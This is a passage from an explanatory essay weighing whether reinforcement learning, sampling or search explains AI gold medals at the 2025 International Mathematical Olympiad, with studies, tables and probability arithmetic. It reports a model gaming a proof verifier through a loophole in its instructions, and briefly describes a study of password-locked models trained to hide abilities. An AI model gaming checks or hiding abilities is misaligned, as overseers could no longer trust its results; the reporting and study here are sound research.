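The theorem is sound, but it hardly restricts real models. The last step in a language model's calculation, called softmax, gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability above zero. Every text therefore has some nonzero probability, including a perfect proof for Problem 6. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. They replace zero with a small cutoff, such as 0.0001, below which an answer is unlikely to turn up in practice, and prove a second theorem about answers below the cutoff. After an update, the probability of such an answer is at most

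γ + (1 − γ)e^β(τ + √(2δ)),

where γ is the share of deliberate exploration, β the strength of the reward's effect, τ the cutoff, and δ a limit on how far the model has moved from the base model, measured by a quantity called KL divergence.

This bound is also weak. Even with no exploration and β close to zero, a δ of 0.02 would allow a nearly impossible answer to reach a probability of 0.2. At a δ of 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. Many training recipes, including the one Yue and colleagues used in their own runs, set no penalty on KL divergence. For that case, Wu and colleagues derive the ideal result of training, which is the base model with all wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. Such a model would always solve a problem that its base model solved once in a billion attempts. Training is therefore limited by how many attempts are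 practical, rather than by reweighting the base model's answers in itself. Only experiments can show how much the limit on attempts matters.

Wu and colleagues also ran such experiments, including one on ProRL, the long training run whose developers had reported new reasoning patterns. They drew up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 2,048 at each problem in other subjects. They found 36 problems that only the trained model solved and 163 that only its starting model solved. In mathematics, the counts were 5 and 56. The trained model did improve on some puzzles, such as colouring the points of a graph. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to combine skills that were each partly reliable, or to write answers in the format the checker expected.

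### Base models that overtake their trained successors

The study by Yue and colleagues is the main evidence for the sharpening view. They first posted it in April 2025, three months before the Olympiad, and revised it that November. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on answers. In mathematics, the training started directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test set.

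The trained models were better at pass@1 on every test set, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two models known for strong results started almost 30 points ahead of their base models but still fell behind as k grew. In a problem-by-problem comparison on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

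To see how this happens during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and held out 821 similar ones for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
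| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the held-out problems, so the model was mostly learning its particular training problems. Pass@256 on the held-out problems had fallen by less than one point by step 150, and it fell fastest during this later period. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training for too long on too few problems. Five other algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 on the held-out problems between 67.0 and 69.7. These runs clearly show that training failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve, but they are weaker evidence that training must narrow it.

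Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a response of T tokens it equals

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(each token | the problem and the tokens before it)),

and a low value means that the model would readily write such a text. On two problems from AIME 2024, the trained model's responses had perplexities under the base model that matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. In other words, they looked like things the base model was especially inclined to write.

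Two problems are a very small sample, and averaging over tokens can hide the step that matters. If the base model gives each token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Lowering the probability of one crucial token to 0.0001 raises the perplexity only to 1.12, but makes the base model 9,000 times less likely to write the whole response.

The comparison with distillation is more convincing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k, whereas the pass@k of a version trained by reinforcement learning fell below the base model's at large k. So comparing pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. If Google DeepMind trained its gold-medal model on the corpus of solutions, that step could have widened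 the range of problems it could solve even if the reinforcement learning did not.

### Getting the gain without the training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, a better way of sampling from the base model should give much the same result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing answers from a "power distribution", in which an answer's probability is proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is usually 4. With α at 4, an answer twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

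Lowering the temperature, the more familiar way to make a model's output less random, sharpens the choice of each token separately, so it can favour a different opening from the power distribution. Suppose opening A leads to one answer with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Low temperature favours B, because its answers have a total probability of 0.6. With α = 2, the power distribution favours A, because 0.4² = 0.16 is more than 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. Karan and Du argue that this helps reasoning by steering the model away from openings that look promising but lead to no good continuation.

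Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would mean adding up every possible answer. Their program approximates it by repeatedly choosing a random point in the draft, having the base model rewrite everything after it, and keeping or rejecting the new version according to the probabilities of the two. It uses no training, no reward and no knowledge of the right answer, but it generates about nine times as many tokens. These are the percentages correct on MATH500 with one submitted answer per problem:

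| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling recovered 87 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, and lowering the temperature recovered two-thirds of it with no extra computation. On a set of programming problems that the training had not covered, power sampling did better than GRPO with all three models. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that draws from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

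Harder problems give a different result. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems of 2022 to 2025 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Power sampling from the base model gave no consistent gain on AIME. On MATH500, it recovered 18 to 27 percent of the training gain across three models. These results probably differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a baseline that was already sampled at a fairly low temperature. Power sampling also worked badly for long answers, and the share that ended without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent.

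They then ran the base model and the trained model side by side. When their top choices for the next token differed, the program used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4 percent of the tokens, and the combination reached 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain. The first word taken from the trained model was always "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other change, recovered 35 percent of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate how the trained model stops to check, cut its accuracy by more than half.

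This is good evidence that the base model already contains most of what a trained model needs, since it wrote 96 percent of the successful solutions. But using the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7 percent. On hard problems, then, training did more than exaggerate existing preferences, because it taught the model to make some choices that the base model did not favour. An average like perplexity can miss such changes.

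The same experiment reproduced the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent. The combination solved 67.5 percent, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A trained model can evidently make useful choices that its own pass@256 doesn't measure, so a crossover doesn't show that training taught it nothing useful.

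### Problems that training does not teach

Even when a model finds correct answers, reinforcement learning may fail to build on them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, tracked individual problems while training three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters with GRPO. They called a problem hard if the untrained model solved it less than 10 percent of the time. Depending on the model, between 16.7 and 30.2 percent of the hard problems were still below 10 percent at the end of training, although the model had produced correct answers to them during training. The models never produced a correct answer to another 23.5 to 47.2 percent, and they steadily learned only 14.2 to 31.6 percent.

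Chen, He and Zhao tested whether the model failed to learn these problems because successes were too rare. They replayed earlier successes so that every group of eight attempts contained exactly one, and the model still did not learn the problems. Relaxing the limits on the size of each update did not help either, nor did raising the number of attempts per group to 64 or fine-tuning the model on another model's correct solutions.

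Many of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. Asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region, the model described the region as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied this by 1/8 without justification, and got the right answer, 32. Rewarding such an attempt teaches the model nothing it can use on other problems. Chen, He and Zhao also found that correct attempts at these problems changed the model's weights in different directions from attempts at other problems, so progress on the rest of the training set did not carry over. Extra training on text before reinforcement learning brought the directions closer together.

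The models are small and the 10 percent threshold is arbitrary, so the percentages may not apply to other models. The pattern still supports the sharpening view, because what the models could learn through reinforcement learning depended heavily on their earlier training. It also matters for proofs, because the volume calculation is a success under an answer reward but would be a failure under a good proof reward. If a problem had only successes of this kind, training with the proof reward would have no successes to reinforce.

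### Do results about answers apply to proofs?

Most of these studies check only the final answer, so Wen and colleagues' objection about lucky answers applies to them. Yue and colleagues saw two trained models fall behind on AIME 2024 when only the answers counted, but one of those models stayed ahead under Wen and colleagues' stricter measure.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some solutions by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they read every correct response to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with correct reasoning in at least one response. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with correct reasoning. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Leaving aside an unclear case, the base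 model then had correct reasoning on five of six hard problems, and the trained model on four of six. Luck does not explain most of the base model's rare successes in this sample, but the sample is small and the AIME figures cover only a 7-billion-parameter model. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a program that passes a full set of tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

The most direct answer comes from formal proofs, where a computer checks every step and a lucky final answer earns no credit. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) applied GRPO to a model that writes proofs in Lean. Training clearly improved the results for 1 to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the starting model proved more of the held-out theorems than the trained model. So the crossover is not just a result of scoring final answers.

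They also found that GRPO contributed to the narrowing because, when a group contained several correct proofs, it usually raised the probability of those that were already likely and almost never that of the rarest. They therefore changed the reward so that a correct proof earned about 0.75 if it was the most likely in a group of 32 and nearly 1 if it was the least likely. Together with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, this substantially improved results at large numbers of attempts but slightly lowered pass@1. The narrowing was thus a fault of the standard method that a modest change could reduce. Both companies described their 2025 methods as new, so those methods may not have had the same fault.

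Lean proofs are still a poor substitute for Olympiad proofs in ordinary prose. The model had already been fine-tuned to write Lean, nearly all of its proofs were shorter than 512 tokens, and most of the training theorems came from a set that an earlier search had shown to be provable. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that skill at problems with checkable answers does not carry over to prose proofs. None of these studies measured a base model's pass@k for complete proofs, which could therefore be far lower than its pass@k for answers.

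### How this view explains the gold medals

One bad step can ruin a proof, so small gains in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long one. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 80 percent of the time. It will complete the proof in about 1.2 percent of attempts (0.8^20). If reinforcement learning raises the figure for each step to 97 percent, the model will complete the proof 54 percent of the time, even though it could already do every step. On the sharpening view, something like this happened between spring and July 2025. The view holds that earlier models could use the standard techniques but guessed from patterns and skipped steps, and that the new training made them complete the argument.

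Some details of the gold-medal results fit this account. Both systems solved Problem 2 by a long calculation, which takes persistence and accuracy more than a new idea. Neither solved Problem 6, where known techniques were apparently not enough. But a system that had gained a new ability could also have failed on the hardest problem of the set, so the failure is only weak evidence for this account.

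If this view is right, a few thousand proofs from either company's base model should include sound ones for Problems 1 to 5. Outsiders cannot test this, and the nearest available evidence is unfavourable. Across MathArena's four runs, each reasoning model wrote 128 drafts for Problem 2, but the proofs the models submitted earned almost no points. The models chose which drafts to submit, so they may have discarded a sound one. If they did not, sound proofs of that problem were either absent or too rare to appear in 128 attempts.

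## The case that search and checking at answer time did much of the work

MathArena used a tournament to choose among finished drafts, so a calculation error in a proof of Problem 2 went uncorrected. Within days of the contest, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang obtained a proof of that problem from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that had failed on it, by having the model check and repair its own work, without any training. Their result is the main support for a third reading of the gold medals, that the scores reflect the performance of a whole system and the trained model is only one part of it. Google DeepMind's system combined parallel lines of reasoning and OpenAI's had a multi-agent component, so search may account for some of the performance that both companies credited to reinforcement learning.

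### Draft, check, repair

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, start from a practical limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call, and on an Olympiad problem it almost always used them all on its first attempt. Their pipeline spreads the work over many calls:

1. The model writes a draft. The instructions put rigour ahead of the final answer, and ask for a partial result if the model cannot find a full proof.
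2. The model reviews and improves the draft with a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. The same model, now prompted as a verifier, goes through the proof line by line and writes a bug report. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
4. The model reviews the bug report, to catch mistaken complaints.
5. The model corrects the proof, or rewrites a passage more clearly where it disagrees with a complaint, and the new version goes back to step 3.
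6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times and gives up if serious errors persist.

Repair can find proofs that independent sampling would almost never produce. In the earlier example, the model gets each step of a 20-step proof right 80 percent of the time, so 1.2 percent of drafts are correct. If a perfect checker points out every wrong step, and each rewrite also succeeds 80 percent of the time, then after two rounds of repair each step is right with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and the whole proof with probability 0.992^20, or about 85 percent. This gain is larger than the one credited to reinforcement learning in that example, and the model's weights have not changed. Real checkers are much worse, but the example shows why Huang and Yang needed only a draft that overlapped substantially with a correct proof, which took no more than 20 drafts for Problem 3.

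In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, the model solved five problems, two of them with hints. Huang and Yang told it to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They argued that both methods are standard and that a larger system would assign them to one of its agents anyway. They later solved both problems without the hints, using more computation but otherwise the same code. The September revision added Grok 4 and GPT-5. With each of the three models, the pipeline produced proofs for Problems 1 to 5 without hints and failed on Problem 6.

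Huang and Yang used MathArena's best-of-32 tournament scores as baselines: 31.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4 percent for Grok 4 and 38.1 percent for GPT-5. The Grok figure is higher than the 5 points out of 42 in the MathArena table above. Huang and Yang reported about 85.7 percent for their own method with every model, although five full solutions out of six is 83.3 percent. MathArena's judges graded the baselines, but Huang and Yang name no outside grader for their own results and offer the printed proofs as evidence. Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified the July result, but thought it was consistent with other evidence that test-time scaling "gets much of the way to gold".

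MathArena then ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a proof contest for university students. According to Huang and Yang, the model scored 57.7 percent alone and 94.5 percent with the pipeline, equivalent to 92nd and 3rd place among 434 contestants. They had released the code before the contest, so they could not have adjusted the pipeline to its problems.

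### The same pipeline on harder problems

Google DeepMind's researchers tried the pipeline on IMO-ProofBench and had human experts grade the proofs. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, report these percentages of the available marks:

| System | Basic set (30 problems) | Advanced set (30 problems) | New problems within the advanced set (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
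| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 17.6 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's pipeline | 69.5 | 24.8 | 17.5 |
| Deep Think, public version | 83.8 | 37.6 | 31.7 |
| Deep Think, gold-medal version | 89.0 | 65.7 | 61.1 |

The pipeline earned 52 of 210 points on the advanced set, 15 more than the model alone. Thirteen of those 15 points came from the 12 problems that Luong and colleagues took or adapted from the 2024 IMO and the 2025 USAMO. The other two came from the 18 problems written for the benchmark, whose solutions the model could not have seen.

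Much of the trouble came from the pipeline's verifier, which accepted a proof for 28 of the 30 problems, though at most seven proofs can have earned full marks. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the model was exploiting a logical loophole in the verifier's instructions. On one problem, the model stated that it had no complete solution and then proved two lesser facts. The verifier checked only those facts and passed the text in 6 of 20 trials. When Dang and colleagues deleted the statement, the verifier rejected the text in all 20 trials. Luong and colleagues also allowed up to 100 runs per problem and stopped when any run returned a proof, which gave wrong proofs many chances to be accepted.

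The 2025 Olympiad suited this kind of search better. Epoch AI cites difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated five of the six problems 25 or lower and Problem 6 at 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy. Even the gold-medal version of Deep Think averaged only 27.6 points out of 42 on the five full papers in the advanced set. Huang and Yang's pipeline could therefore solve five of the 2025 problems and still do poorly on the benchmark.

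A better-designed search came much closer to the gold-medal version. Dang and colleagues' program works on four proofs at a time. When progress stalls, it extracts the unproved claims that a proof depends on and gives them to fresh copies of the model, which try to prove or disprove each claim without seeing the flawed proof. Any claims they settle go into the next round. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this scored 55 percent on the advanced set, more than three quarters of the way from the model's score alone to the gold-medal version's. A plain loop of solving and checking, with a generous token budget, reached 34.3 percent. Dang and colleagues' pipeline cost about $41 per problem, compared with the $372 they estimate for Huang and Yang's, so the way the search was organised mattered at least as much as the amount of searching.

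The comparison with the gold-medal version is rough. An automatic grader produced most of Dang and colleagues' scores, although their human experts graded one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and largely agreed with the grader. Dang and colleagues also designed their search in response to earlier failures on this benchmark, which may have inflated their scores. Google DeepMind used the same benchmark to develop the gold-medal model and measured about 170 internal systems on the advanced set, so the model's 65.7 percent may also be inflated.

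### The two versions of Deep Think

If long computation explains the gold medal, a similar system that runs for less time should do clearly worse. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes the public model of August 2025 as a "variation" of the one that won gold. The gold-medal version takes hours to work on a hard problem. The public version is faster and reached bronze level on the 2025 IMO in Google's internal evaluation. Epoch AI gives that score as 61 percent, or about 26 points, nine short of gold.

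Epoch AI also gave the public version two of the harder problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and got no solution. One was to find how many attempts a snail needs to cross a grid with hidden monsters. Four of the ten responses gave the right answer, 3, but their reasoning was completely wrong. On the other problem, nine responses gave the wrong constant, and the tenth gave the right one but could not prove it. The model failed even though both problems had been public before its knowledge cutoff, which should have made them easier. On Luong and colleagues' altered forms of the six 2024 problems, the gold-medal version earned 32 of 42 points, while the public version earned 17.

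The two versions differ much less at other tasks. Luong and colleagues found that the gold-medal version scored 80.0 percent on 400 Olympiad problems with short answers, and the public one 71.8. When they asked each version to sort 1,000 written solutions into four grades, the gold-medal version was right 50.2 percent of the time and the public one 52.5. The gold-medal version's advantage was therefore mostly in writing proofs. Longer search would have this effect, but so would more training in writing proofs.

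Google has not said whether the two versions have the same weights. In the gold-medal announcement, quoted by Willison, Google said it "additionally trained this version of Gemini" with new reinforcement learning, which might mean that only that version had the training. But Google's August post credits new reinforcement learning for the public version too, and says it encourages the model to use extended lines of reasoning. If it does, the effects of training and search are hard to separate, because a model that has learned to use hours of parallel reasoning loses part of the benefit of its training when it has only minutes. Epoch AI also reports that, according to a Google representative, the company used AlphaProof, its 2024 system for formal proofs, to generate training data for Deep Think.

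### What checking requires of the model

Search needs a checker that can tell sound proofs from unsound ones. Let p be the share of drafts that are sound, a the chance that the checker passes a sound proof, and b the chance that it passes an unsound one. If a system accepts only proofs that pass m independent checks, the share of accepted proofs that are sound is

p·a^m / (p·a^m + (1 − p)·b^m).

If 2 percent of drafts are sound, and the checker passes 90 percent of sound proofs and 30 percent of unsound ones, then 6 percent of the proofs that pass one check are sound, as are 83 percent of those that pass five. If the checker instead passes 80 percent of unsound proofs, only 4 percent of the proofs that pass five checks are sound. Some models of spring 2025 were probably closer to this second case, since o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave USAMO proofs much higher marks than they deserved. A search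 that relied on such a model to check proofs would mostly have selected unsound ones.

The ability to check proofs can come from training. Moshkov and colleagues had three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra check the same 300 proofs eight times each, and counted a proof as accepted only if it passed all eight checks. The general release accepted 31.6 percent of the wrong proofs. A version with further reinforcement learning on proofs accepted 12.4 percent, and a version fine-tuned on proofs and checks written by another model accepted 4.5 percent. Both of these versions also rejected well over half of the correct proofs, so part of the change was greater strictness. That strictness is worthwhile in a search because a rejected proof can return in the next round, while work on a problem stops once a wrong proof is accepted.

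Repeated checks do not help when every check makes the same error. One invalid proof in the test received full marks in all 24 checks by the three versions. A milder case involved Nvidia's system at the 2026 Olympiad. It found all six of its submitted proofs within 100 minutes and gained nothing from the rest of the 4.5-hour sessions. Its own checkers and a jury of models from other companies each gave the proofs about 32 points in total, while the official score was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, each of which received one point from the official graders.

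Reinforcement learning therefore remains part of the explanation even where nobody trained a model specially. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 are all reasoning models, whose developers had already applied reinforcement learning. Huang and Yang call Gemini 2.5 Pro a "base model", but they mean the model their pipeline runs on, not one that has only been pretrained. Dang and colleagues' pipeline also produced large gains with models that score poorly in a single call. On the advanced set, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 15.2 to 66.7 percent and Claude 4.6 Opus from 23.8 to 85.7 percent, but both had also been through extensive post-training. A model with only pretraining might fail in such a pipeline simply because it does not reliably follow an instruction to write a bug report, so a fair test would need worked examples in the prompt or a little fine-tuning.

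### Was search necessary, and was it sufficient?

The newly trained models would probably have missed gold in July 2025 without search. Single calls to strong public models earned a quarter of the marks or less on the advanced set, even with Claude 4.6 Opus in 2026, and the faster Deep Think scored only at bronze level. But nobody outside the companies can be sure without single-attempt scores for the gold-medal models. A model with much better training might have needed little search to solve five fairly easy problems.

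A separate claim is that enough search around an existing model would have won gold without the new training. Huang and Yang's proofs make this plausible for the 2025 IMO problems. On harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse than the gold-medal system when run in their pipeline, and still somewhat worse with the better search of 2026.

Moshkov and colleagues ran the same search on each version of Nemotron. On 30 development problems worth 210 points, the general release had earned 34 points from accepted proofs after one round and 145 after eight. Counting its best unaccepted proofs as well, it finished with 162, against 180 for the specialist version, which had further reinforcement learning. Search thus brought the general model most of the way to the specialist's score. Part of the growth over eight rounds came from the choice of problems, however, because the team had deliberately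 included ten that the general model first solved in rounds 3 to 8 of an earlier run. More drafts alone did little, as doubling the specialist's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised its score from 135 to 139.

Even if search was enough to reach gold, Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have done it another way. A developer can reach 35 points by having a model repair weak drafts many times or by training a model whose drafts need little repair, and readers can't tell from the finished proofs which happened. Search may also be enough without the new training but still depend on other reinforcement learning. Testing that would require a similar search around a model that had only been pretrained, and none of these four studies ran one.

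## What it means for proof-writing to be absent from a base model

Suppose someone ran a search like Huang and Yang's with a model that had only been pretrained, and the system solved none of the 2025 problems. Some researchers would conclude that the base model could not write Olympiad proofs. Others would reply that it needed more attempts, better instructions, or a short round of training to bring out what it already knew. The two groups would mean different things by "absent", and proof-writing can be absent from a base model in one sense but not the other.

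### Four senses of "absent"

In the strictest sense, an ability is absent if the base model gives every correct solution a probability of exactly zero. The support argument relies on this sense, but no real language model lacks an ability in this way. Yue and colleagues concede that even a program choosing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce correct reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular 1,000-token proof about once in 10^5000 attempts. Nobody would call that an ability, so a model needs more than a nonzero probability of success to have one.

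Sampling settings, however, can reduce a proof's probability to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues used a common setting, top-p at 0.95. At each step, this setting keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 95 percent of the probability, and discards the rest. If a proof depends on a discarded token, the model will never write it under that setting, but might with the setting switched off.

In a more practical sense, which matches the definition of expansion, an ability is absent if no correct solution turns up in a feasible number of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems, and correct answers to many of them were rare. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule that if n attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. So 128 failures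 in 128 attempts show only that the rate is probably below 2.3 percent.

Plain sampling can also underestimate a base model's ability, because the model hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Yue and colleagues gave base models the problem without worked examples, to keep the comparison with the trained models fair. They note that base models often respond to such prompts with badly formatted or nonsensical text. Adding a few example proofs to the prompt might help a lot, and so might a search that repairs drafts. In a third sense of "absent", therefore, a base model lacks an ability only if good prompts and search also fail to produce it.

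*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. It also requires a model to show a capability consistently across similar questions and prompts, so one success in thousands would not count. Under this definition, a finding of absence is always provisional because nobody can try every prompt.

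Finally, an ability may resist prompting but appear after very light fine-tuning, in which case the training probably uncovered an existing ability more than it taught a new one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) tested this with models trained to hide some abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden abilities in full without the password. Greenblatt and Roger warn that the method may be unreliable where good demonstrations are not available, but thousands of good solutions to Olympiad problems are in print. However, a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that pretraining left half-formed.

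Reinforcement learning can improve a model's mathematics by changing very few parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K and from 3.3 to 16.0 percent on AIME 2024, where training all 7.6 billion weights reached 20.0 percent. Twenty-six bytes cannot hold much mathematics, so nearly all the skill must have been in the model already. However, that model had already been through post-training, so it was not a base model. The result also varied between models. Training 196 parameters recovered 87 percent of the average gain for this model, but only 29 percent for a mathematics model from the same family.

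Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. They add up, over the training examples,

(loss on the example before training on it) − (final model's average loss on new examples).

Loss is the number of bits needed to encode the right output using the model's predictions. Suppose a model's loss starts 3 bits per example above its final level. The model absorbs about 15 bits if its loss reaches that level after five examples, and about 15,000 if the loss falls steadily over 10,000 examples. Two such models could have scored the same before training, which is why Donoway and colleagues say that test scores alone cannot distinguish a latent ability from a missing one. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to tasks such as arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, and reports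 that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The cutoff for "light" training is still a matter of choice.

### Which sense each view needs

The table shows what each of the three readings of the gold medals has to say about the base model.

| Proof-writing is absent in the sense that... | New-ability view | Sharpening view | Search view |
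|---|---|---|---|
| sound proofs have zero probability | Does not need this | Uses this in the support theorem, but no real model meets it | Does not need this |
| feasible sampling finds no sound proof | Must be true | Must be false | Can be true or false |
| good prompts and search find no sound proof | Must be true if training was necessary | Should be false | Must be false if search was enough |
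| light fine-tuning does not bring proofs out | Must be true if training taught the skill from scratch | Should be false | Can be true or false |

Some of the disagreement disappears once "absent" is defined. Imagine a base model that never writes a sound proof in 256 attempts, would write one if given 50,000, and writes one within an hour when a search program repairs its drafts. Supporters of each view could describe this model accurately and claim to be right. They would also make the same predictions about it, so an experiment could not settle their argument.

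The remaining factual questions are how rare sound proofs are in the base model's output, how much prompting and search help, and whether any necessary step is beyond the model. Different senses of "absent" can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same training. If reinforcement learning works through a very small change to the weights, it may produce proofs that sampling the base model would never have found and still count as bringing out a latent ability.

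### A 40-step proof

Consider a proof of 40 steps, twice as long as the earlier example, and a base model that again gets each step right 80 percent of the time. The chance of a complete proof is

0.8^40 ≈ 0.000133,

or about once in 7,500 attempts. Its pass@256 is about 3 percent and its pass@10,000 about 74 percent. Now suppose that reinforcement learning raises the reliability of each step to 98 percent. The model completes the proof about 45 percent of the time (0.98^40), so two or three attempts will usually be enough.

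Whether this is a new ability depends on what "absent" means. The base model would nearly always fail in 256 attempts but almost certainly succeed in 50,000, so the change counts as expansion by the first standard and sharpening by the second. The single steps are not new, since the base model already got each one right four times in five. But a student who improved this much would have learned something important, which is how to carry a long argument through without a mistake. It seems fair to call that a new ability to complete proofs, provided nobody takes it to mean that the model learned new mathematics.

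Wang and colleagues make the same argument with shorter chains. A five-step chain succeeds 0.24 percent of the time if each step has a 30 percent chance of success, and 16.8 percent of the time if each has a 70 percent chance. To test the idea, they used invented puzzles, such as adding numbers in a coded alphabet or combining moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models from three families with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 percent became reliably solvable after training, with an average success rate of about 60 percent.

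Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities, but they explain it as amplifying skills the model already had. Someone who holds the sharpening view could accept all of their results. Some of the chains they classed as "unsolvable" under their cutoff may also have needed only a larger sample. A chain with a true success rate of 0.24 percent would produce at least one success about 27 percent of the time in 128 attempts, and about 91 percent of the time in 1,000. Most of the starting models had also been through instruction tuning, so they were not base models in the strict sense.

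The arithmetic assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never goes back to fix an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the same assumptions to work out how long a task a model can finish. For a step reliability of p, the length at which its success rate falls to one half is about

ln(0.5) / ln(p),

which is about 3 steps at 80 percent and 34 at 98 percent. They then tested real models on an easy task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and found that steps were not independent. When they planted errors in a model's record of its earlier answers, it made more errors later. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reason at length before answering did not. Some of what training adds may therefore be the ability to keep going properly after a slip, which a single figure for step reliability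 leaves out.

Errors can also cluster on particular steps. *LEAD* (2026) reports that in long puzzles they concentrate on a few hard ones. Clustering changes the example enormously, even if the average reliability stays at 80 percent:

- If 30 steps never fail and the other 10 succeed 20 percent of the time, the whole proof succeeds about once in 10 million attempts.
- If all steps are alike and independent, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts.
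- If one attempt in ten starts with a good approach and then gets 98 percent of its steps right, while the rest get 78 percent right, it succeeds about once in 22 attempts.

A model's average step reliability is not enough to determine whether its samples contain sound proofs. The hardest case for the sharpening view is a proof that depends on a few steps the base model almost never finds, because no realistic amount of sampling would produce it.

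### Why the gold medals do not test absence

Absence is a property of the base model, and neither company published graded proofs by its base model. The gold scores therefore do not measure absence in any of the four senses. They could still be indirect evidence if a gold score were much more likely on one view than on another. Let E be the hypothesis that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could prove, and S the hypothesis that it sharpened existing abilities and search did the rest. By Bayes' rule,

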